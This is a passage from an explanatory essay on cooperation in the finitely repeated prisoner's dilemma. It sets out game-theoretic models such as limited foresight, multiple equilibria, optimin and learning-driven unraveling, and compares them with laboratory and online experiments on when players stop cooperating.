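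The player with the 5 learns in round 6 that the match will last ten rounds, while the player with the 10 still thinks it may go on to round 15. With the Iowa payoffs, cooperating in round 10 costs him 350 points if that round is the last, because his partner knows it is and will defect. If the match goes on, cooperating gains him 2,250 points, because several more cooperative rounds can follow. Weighing the two, he cooperates. His partner can foresee this, which gives her a reason not to defect in round 9. She would gain 200 points by defecting then, but she would lose the chance to exploit him in round 10, which is worth 650. So both cooperate for nine rounds, and she defects alone in the tenth.

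Both players know that the match will end, and each knows that the other knows, but backward induction cannot start because the last round is not common knowledge. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), the published version, confirms that cooperation until the second-last round is an equilibrium outcome. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. In the experiment, many players cooperated beyond the number they had received.

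Cooperation is possible with much less uncertainty. In *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Neyman assumes that the players always know the length to within one round, and nearly always know it exactly, but don't have unlimited knowledge of each other's knowledge. In a match of about 1,000 rounds, with his measure of the doubt set at 1 percent, there is a 99 percent probability that both players know the length, both know that both know it, and so on for about ten levels. Each step back from the last round uses up one level, so the reasoning stops about ten rounds from the end and doesn't rule out cooperation before then. *Cooperation in repeated games*, the later journal article, describes the necessary departure from common knowledge as exponentially small. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, point out that the construction requires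 some chance, however tiny, that the match will go on for arbitrarily long.

This relaxation produces high cooperation until just before the end, and in the example with two numbers even some cooperation in the last round. It fits many real relationships well but explains the Iowa matches poorly, because their length was common knowledge.

A later experiment by Bruttel and co-authors let players choose not to learn the length of their match. Pairs who did not know it avoided the usual drop in cooperation at the end, which is good evidence that knowing which round is last causes the drop. But their cooperation declined faster in the middle rounds, especially when players were unaware that their partner had also chosen not to know.

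### Players who look only a few rounds ahead

A player may know when the match ends and still not think that far ahead. Philippe Jehiel has modeled players who forecast correctly, but only for the near future.

Suppose a player considers the current round and the next two, and expects her partner to cooperate until she cheats him. Defecting in round 1 would give her 1,700 points over the three rounds, and cooperating in all three would give her 2,400. Her best plan is to cooperate twice and defect in round 3, which gives her 2,600. But in round 3 she considers rounds 3 to 5, and her best plan is again to defect two rounds later. She keeps postponing her defection until she reaches round 8, when the three rounds she considers are the last three. If she still expects her partner to cooperate until she cheats him, she defects in round 10. If she realizes that he has the same plan, she defects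 in round 9 or round 8. Either way, the first seven rounds are cooperative, and a longer match only adds more cooperative rounds at the start.

A limit on how far players reason about each other's reasoning has a similar effect. Each level of certainty about her partner's rationality forces a player to defect in only one more round at the end, so a player with two levels has to defect only in the last three rounds. Before then, almost anything can be rational, depending on what she expects. She may defect in round 3 because she thinks her partner will forgive her, or forgive his defection because she thinks doing so will restore cooperation. Such forgiveness could explain the many Iowa pairs in which somebody cooperated after a defection.

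Limited foresight fits the high early cooperation, the late collapse and the effect of longer matches. It resembles Cox and colleagues' account, in which players merely guess when their partner will stop cooperating. Both accounts have the weakness that the theorist can choose the length of foresight, or the guesses, to match the round in which cooperation breaks down. Neither explains why almost a quarter of players cooperated in round 10, since even a selfish player who considers only the current round would defect.

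### One-round games with two equilibria

The argument that selfish players won't cooperate depends as much on the equilibrium being unique as on the players knowing when the game ends. We could add a third action to the Iowa game, walking away, which earns something only if both players choose it.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column walks away |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 800, 800 | 0, 1000 | 0, 0 |
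| **Row defects** | 1000, 0 | 350, 350 | 0, 0 |
| **Row walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium of a single round, but so is both players walking away. In a two-round match, the players can agree to cooperate in round 1 and then both defect if neither has cheated, or both walk away if someone has. A player who cheats gains 200 points in round 1 but loses 250 in round 2. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to walk away can do no better than to walk away too. In a ten-round match, the same threat supports nine rounds of cooperation followed by mutual defection.

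Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general result of this kind in 1985. As Milchtaich and Weiss summarize it for two players, if the one-round game has, for each player, two equilibria that give him different payoffs, a long enough match can come close to almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows.

The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet this condition. Its only equilibrium already gives each player 350 points, the lowest payoff a partner can force on them, so neither player can threaten the other with anything worse. The example produces the observed pattern of cooperation, including its collapse, but the Iowa students were playing a different game.

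Selfish players can also cooperate when defecting lowers their later payoffs, a deterrent that is missing when payoffs are fixed. Janssen, Gorter and van de Meerendonk (1997), in *Cooperation in a modified version of the finitely repeated prisoners’ dilemma game*, consider a shared resource such as a fishery, where overfishing now makes fishing less profitable for everyone later. Each round is still a prisoner's dilemma. In a two-round match with the Iowa payoffs, both players overfish in round 2 whatever happened in round 1. But if one player's overfishing in round 1 lowers both players' later payoffs by more than 200 points, cooperating in round 1 is an equilibrium. In longer matches, players can cooperate at first and defect near the end, when too few rounds remain for the damage to matter. Firms that sell durable goods are in a similar position, since selling too much now reduces later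 demand. This mechanism may well matter for real cartels, but it was absent from the laboratory, where the payoffs stayed the same.

Milchtaich and Weiss instead let the players' attitudes change. Their players begin selfish, but each round of mutual cooperation makes them care more about the two players' average payoff and less about their own. If the weight on a player's own payoff shrinks by a tenth each round, then after five cooperative rounds she values defecting on a cooperator at about 795 points and cooperating at 800, so from then on she would cooperate even in the last round. This can explain why some people cooperate to the end with a partner who has treated them well, but the model predicts the opposite of the collapse in cooperation that most experimenters observe.

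### Judging a plan by its worst case

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ismail (2023), in *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance*, allows pairs of strategies where a player could gain this way, and considers how much the change would hurt the partner. For each pair, he finds the least each player could get if the partner profitably changed strategy. An *optimin* is a pair of strategies for which no other pair raises one player's minimum without lowering the other's.

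Suppose both players use tit-for-tat in an Iowa match. A partner can profit only by defecting in round 10, because defecting earlier loses him more points than it gains. A player who sticks to tit-for-tat is then sure of 7,200 points, about twice the 3,500 from mutual defection. Ismail's own example is a 100-round match with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where tit-for-tat guarantees 297 points and mutual defection gives 100.

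The guarantee shrinks as the match goes on. With two rounds left in the Iowa experiment, tit-for-tat guarantees 800 points and mutual defection gives 700, but with one round left the figures are 0 and 350. This favors cooperation through round 9 and defection in round 10, when cooperation collapsed. With Andreoni and Miller's payoffs, the comparison already favors defection with three rounds left, by 12 points to 11, and their subjects' cooperation did begin to fail earlier than in Iowa. No part of this calculation was chosen to fit either experiment.

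It is less clear why a selfish player would reason this way. If both players expect defection in round 10, defecting in round 9 becomes profitable too. The guarantee for the last two rounds then falls from 800 points to 350, and cooperation begins to unravel backward in the usual way. So optimin matches the timing only if players consider the risk of a late betrayal but don't plan around it. In a single round, the only optimin is mutual defection.

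## What players learn over many matches

Each Iowa student played only two ten-round matches, which is little practice at a game whose solution takes ten steps of reasoning. Perhaps people cooperate at first because they have not yet learned that it pays to defect before their partner does. A player whose partner defects in round 9 may plan to defect in round 8 of her next match. Her later partners learn the same from her, and the first defection moves toward round 1. This process, called unraveling, leads to the same outcome as backward induction, but players reach it by trial and error.

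This learning hypothesis and the reputation model both predict high cooperation early in a match and a collapse near the end, so a single match cannot distinguish them. Over the next twenty matches, the reputation model predicts a collapse at about the same point each time, whereas if cooperation comes from inexperience, the collapse should come earlier and earlier until no cooperation remains. A taste for cooperating should persist however many matches people play, though conditional cooperators may stop cooperating once they learn how often others defect.

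The first two ideas can also be combined. Kreps and colleagues take players' prior belief about the share of conditional cooperators as given, but real players could learn that share from match to match. The round in which cooperation collapses would then shift for a while and settle.

### Learning to cooperate, then to defect

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 ten-round matches. They sat in separate rooms and announced their choices over an intercom. They said what they expected their opponents to do and wrote down their reasons. Mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs and mutual defection 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 145 and the other player lost 50.

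The students first learned to cooperate. Selten and Stoecker called a match cooperative if both players cooperated for at least the first four rounds and neither cooperated again after the round of the first defection. Only two of the 18 first matches fitted this description, but 86 of the 90 matches in the last five sets did. Once the students had learned this pattern, they began planning to defect earlier. The round in which they planned to defect first, counting "never" as 11, averaged 9.2 in the thirteenth match and 7.4 in the twenty-fifth. The average fell in all six separate groups of students, though one group finished at 5.5 and another at 9.0.

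Selten and Stoecker argue that the reputation model fails because it predicts that players will show the pattern of experienced players from the first match. This objection is fair if the model is meant to describe beginners, but weaker if an equilibrium is where players end up after practice. The drift after the thirteenth match is a bigger problem for the model, because by then nearly all the students were playing as it predicts.

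Players in their own model do not optimize. Each player plans the round in which to first defect, keeps that plan from match to match, and adjusts it by at most one round at a time.

- If the partner defected before she planned to, she moves her plan one round earlier with probability α.
- If both defected in the same round, she moves it one round earlier with probability β.
- If she defected first, she moves it one round later with probability γ, because the partner might have gone on cooperating.

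In 585 observations, students moved in a direction that the model rules out only 21 times.

Unraveling need not be complete in this model. Selten and Stoecker calculated what happens in a very large population that starts out fully cooperative and shares the same three probabilities. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, planned defections settle in rounds 8 to 10 if α is 0.355, but in rounds 1 to 3 if α is 0.356. So cooperation can last among selfish players if those who defect first worry enough that they defected too early. The Bielefeld students were not close to this threshold. Selten and Stoecker could estimate the probabilities for 34 of them, and the averages were about 0.50 for α, 0.29 for β and 0.31 for γ, which points to unraveling. In a small group, the model implies that everybody eventually defects from round 1, since nobody ever moves past the latest plan in the group. Selten and Stoecker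 warn that this conclusion may not hold if players occasionally move in the "wrong" direction.

Three of the 35 students never planned to defect, and their written reasons show that they refused on principle.

### Fixed and random endings

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) makes it unlikely that cooperation falls in long experiments just because people get bored or lose their goodwill. In half of the sessions, held at the University of California, Los Angeles, matches lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a die decided after each round whether the match continued, with the odds set to give the same average lengths. The 390 students were rotated among partners, as in Iowa, so that a player's conduct could not affect how later partners treated her.

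The students learned to defect only in games with a known last round. In games with four fixed rounds, cooperation fell from 32 percent of choices in the first match to 25 percent in the fifth. In one-round games in the same sessions, it fell from 27 to 12 percent. When a die determined the length of the game, with an average of four rounds, cooperation rose from 40 to 47 percent.

From the fourth match on, 46 percent of players cooperated in round 1 of the matches of random length, against 35 percent in the fixed four-round matches, although the expected number of rounds was the same. By round 4 the rates were 35 and 11 percent, the latter being about the rate in one-round games. Dal Bó suggests that people seldom know in advance when they will last deal with someone, so they arrive with habits suited to relationships with no known end and need time to adapt. That supports the learning hypothesis,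 but after several matches about a third of players still cooperated in the first round of a four-round match.

### Why experiments disagreed about experience

Andreoni and Miller's data seem to contradict the Bielefeld result. Over their twenty ten-round matches, the average round of first defection moved later, from 1.5 to 5.5. To find out why, Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from five experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one at New York University, in which most subjects played 30 matches.

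Their answer is that players learn two things at once: to follow a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round or an earlier defection, and to choose an earlier round. Suppose a player always plans to defect from round 5, but in each earlier round she has a 10 percent chance of defecting by mistake or as an experiment. If her partner does not defect first, her first defection comes on average in round 4.1. Once she stops making these early defections, it comes in round 5, so she appears to have become more cooperative although her plan has not changed.

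The new experiment shows both kinds of learning in its most cooperative treatment, which had eight rounds and mild temptation. In the first match, 57 percent of play fitted a threshold strategy, and in the last, 89 percent. On average, the first defection came later over the early matches, while the last round in which anyone cooperated kept coming earlier, until the two were nearly the same. Among pairs who both cooperated in round 1, the most common round for the first defection moved steadily earlier, by about one round every ten matches.

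Average cooperation therefore depends on when the experimenter stops. In this treatment it was 48 percent in the first match, 61 percent in the eighth and 52 percent in the thirtieth. An experimenter who stopped after eight matches would have reported that experience increases cooperation and missed the later decline.

### The risk of cooperating first

The new experiment had four treatments, combining two sets of payoffs with matches of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always gave each player 51, and mutual defection 39. When only one player defected, the defector got 63 and the partner 22 under the "easy" payoffs, while under the "difficult" payoffs the defector got 87 and the partner 5.

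To compare the treatments, Embrey and colleagues use a measure of how risky it is to start by cooperating. Suppose a player considers only two strategies, grim and always defecting, and believes that her partner will play one of them. She should choose grim if she thinks the chance that he plays it is at least

(P − S)/((P − S) + N(R − P) − (T − P)).

The numerator is what she loses in round 1 if he is a defector. The other two terms in the denominator are what she gains over defecting if he plays grim. In the difficult four-round game, playing grim and defecting both earn 204 points against a grim player, so she would have to be certain that he plays grim.

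| Payoffs | Rounds | Belief needed | Round 1 cooperation, matches 1–15 | Round 1 cooperation, matches 16–30 | All rounds, matches 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 9% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 33% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 21% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 55% |

Longer matches seem to increase cooperation mainly because they make cooperation worth more while the possible loss in round 1 stays the same. The key comparison is between the two middle treatments, which have the same required belief but last four and eight rounds. First-round cooperation was statistically similar in the two, although the eight-round match takes twice as many steps to reason back through. This is evidence against economists' common explanation that people cooperate more in long matches because they find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. But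 with three sessions per treatment and a 12-point gap in the later matches, length may also have some separate effect.

This counts against limited foresight as the main reason people begin by cooperating, but not against reputation. For the Iowa payoffs the formula gives 8.3 percent, almost the same as the 8.0 percent above which egoists gain by pretending to be conditional cooperators. The two figures measure nearly the same gamble. But a player who thinks her partner has not yet learned to defect early has enough reason to take it, even if she does not suspect him of being an altruist.

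### Why unraveling is slow

Thirty matches are too few to show where unraveling ends, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each subject and simulated longer sessions. In the model, players form beliefs about which strategies others use and usually choose the strategy that pays best against them. In three of the simulated treatments, first-round cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. In the easy eight-round treatment, it was still above 80 percent after 1,000 matches, though slowly declining.

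They then gave the simulated players from that treatment the difficult payoffs. Cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches, so the payoffs explain the persistence better than any special patience in those players. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations sped up unraveling only a little.

Players learn slowly under the easy payoffs because defecting a round or two late loses them few points. Suppose the partner plans to defect from round 7 of eight. The best reply is to defect from round 6, which earns 396 points. Waiting until round 7 earns 384, and waiting until round 8 earns 367. Defecting much too early loses more, since a player who defects from the start earns only 336.

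Players' beliefs also lag behind events, as Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) found in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*. Some of their 302 subjects played the easy eight-round match, and the others played with the same payoffs and a 7 in 8 chance of another round. After four matches, subjects began to state in every round how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate, with a prize that rewarded accuracy.

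On average, subjects' beliefs about whether their partner would cooperate were right to within a few percentage points. They also distinguished between the two games. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects in the fixed-length match put the chance of cooperation in round 8 below 60 percent, while those in the open-ended match put it above 95 percent. The errors came as cooperation unraveled. After six rounds of mutual cooperation, subjects overestimated the chance that their partner would cooperate in round 7 by 13 percentage points, and they foresaw only about 60 percent of the drop from round 6 to round 7. Their beliefs moved in the right direction with experience, but too slowly to catch up. Aoyagi and colleagues estimate that for 80 percent of subjects, the best reply to their own beliefs was to cooperate longer than was most profitable.

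### Do players hold the beliefs that reputation needs?

The reputation model requires egoists to believe that some partners will cooperate to the end with anyone who does the same. Aoyagi and colleagues used the round-by-round answers to work out which strategies each group of players expected to meet. The table compares the average expectation with their estimate of actual play in the eight-round match.

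| Partner's strategy | Share expected | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Defects from the start | 7% | 12% |
| Cooperates, then defects from round 7 | 30% | 30% |
| Cooperates, then defects in round 8 | 29% | 22% |
| Never defects first | at least 30% | 24% |

The remainder consists of less common strategies. With these payoffs, egoists gain by cooperating at first if more than about 17 percent of partners never defect first. Both the share that players expected on average and the actual share were higher. So players have the doubt about their partners that the reputation model requires, and it is much larger than the 1 percent that Kreps and colleagues needed in long matches.

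About 8 percent of players planned to defect from round 6, and they did not share this average belief. They thought their partner would almost certainly defect from round 7. They cooperated for five rounds because they expected to defect one round before their partner, not because they suspected the partner was altruistic. Cox and colleagues' model of naive beliefs uses the same reasoning. Such beliefs cannot all be correct, because two partners cannot each defect one round before the other, and this is why these players keep defecting earlier.

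The beliefs also weaken the defense that the Iowa players who defected in round 1 had lower priors than the rest. In the fixed match of Aoyagi and colleagues, first-round defectors were on average about as optimistic about their partners as first-round cooperators, and 55 percent of the players who thought cooperation unlikely cooperated anyway. Players who always defected thought there was about a three-quarters chance that their partner would cooperate for at least six rounds. A selfish player with that belief should cooperate for several rounds before defecting. In the open-ended match, defectors were clearly more pessimistic than cooperators.

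### Twenty days of matches

Nachbar (1992), in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated evolution, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Exploiters eventually wiped out cooperation, but before that the population could appear to have settled, with partial cooperation remaining common for long periods. He also attributed the success of cooperation in Axelrod's well-known simulation to the strategies that Axelrod allowed, which left no equilibrium of pure defection. A steady rate of cooperation over thirty matches, or even a thousand simulated ones, may therefore be temporary.

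Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) collected much longer records in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them play twenty ten-round matches on each of twenty consecutive weekdays in August 2015. Ninety-four people finished, most after playing close to 400 matches. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 7, 5, 3 and 1.

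During the first week, play unraveled much as it had in Bielefeld and New York. From about the seventh day, the distribution of first defections stopped changing detectably from day to day. Overall cooperation stayed above 84 percent throughout, so unraveling had ended cooperation only in the last few rounds.

The players had by then split into two groups. Fifty-eight started out willing to cooperate to the end and then moved their first defection to round 10, 9, 8 or 7. The other 36, or 38 percent, played at least four fifths of their matches in the stable period without planning to defect first. These 36 earned less than the others on every day after the first. In an exit survey, 33 of them said they had deliberately cooperated as long as their partner did, so inattention doesn't explain their play.

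More than 40 percent of the players looked like conditional cooperators at the beginning but later gave in and defected first, so a single session would have overstated the number of conditional cooperators. One of these players, after being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, wrote that they "inevitably began defecting first on the last round, then in the 9th".

The learning was also less permanent than a simple learning model implies, and players seem to have started each day a little more trusting than they ended the previous one. Between the last match of one day and the first match of the next, cooperation rose by about 17 percentage points in round 9 and 14 in round 10.

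### Whether lasting cooperation needs altruists

Mao and colleagues simulated selfish players who learn from their past opponents, mixed with a share of players who never defect first. Without any of the latter, the selfish players learned to defect earlier and earlier, and cooperation unraveled almost all the way to round 1 within 400 matches. When 40 percent of players never defected first, the unraveling stopped, with selfish players most commonly defecting from round 9, and cooperation was still steady after 4,000 matches. Preventing complete unraveling took at least about 10 percent.

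That is also the share of altruists above which egoists in a ten-round match gain by pretending to be altruists. For these payoffs it is 2/(2 + 18), or 10%, and complete defection cannot last above it.

The reputation model fits the experienced players surprisingly well when its prior matches the real population. With these payoffs and a prior of 40 percent, it has an equilibrium in which egoists always cooperate through round 7. If their partners keep cooperating, a third of the egoists first defect in round 8, half in round 9 and a sixth in round 10, for an average of 8.8. Mao and colleagues' selfish players first defected in round 8.2 on average in the stable period. The model does not describe how they got there, which took a week of play. Its prior is also much larger than a small doubt about the partner's type, because over a third of the population did behave like the type that egoists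 imitate.

The Bielefeld students fit the same account. With their payoffs, preventing complete unraveling requires a share of 60/510, or about 12 percent. Only three of the 35 students, or 9 percent, refused on principle to defect first, which is slightly too few, and cooperation in the group was still shrinking after 25 matches. Three people are too few for a reliable percentage, but the comparison suggests why unraveling may stop in one population and continue in another. Payoffs and match length matter as well, since a stronger fear of being cheated or a shorter match raises the required share.

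Cooperation can last for some time even if nobody gives up earnings to maintain it. Embrey and colleagues' simulated players kept cooperating in early rounds for hundreds of matches, mainly because the payoffs gave them little incentive to defect sooner. In Selten and Stoecker's large population, players who feared defecting too early could sustain cooperation indefinitely. In the longest experiment, however, cooperation stopped declining while a large minority kept giving up earnings to maintain it, and the selfish majority defected only near the end.

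Not all the players who gave up money to cooperate did so because they cared about their partners. In the exit survey, some wrote that they wanted a good result for both players, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. Some said that cooperating was the rational choice in such a long experiment, and a few gave no reason beyond the rule they followed. Cooperating could plausibly have been in their own interest. Each session had fewer than 60 players, so over 400 matches each person met every other about seven times, and the players could have guessed this even though they could not identify one another. A player who defected might therefore have made the whole group less cooperative and earned less in later matches. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, and leave open whether cooperation would have lasted among people who did not expect to meet again.
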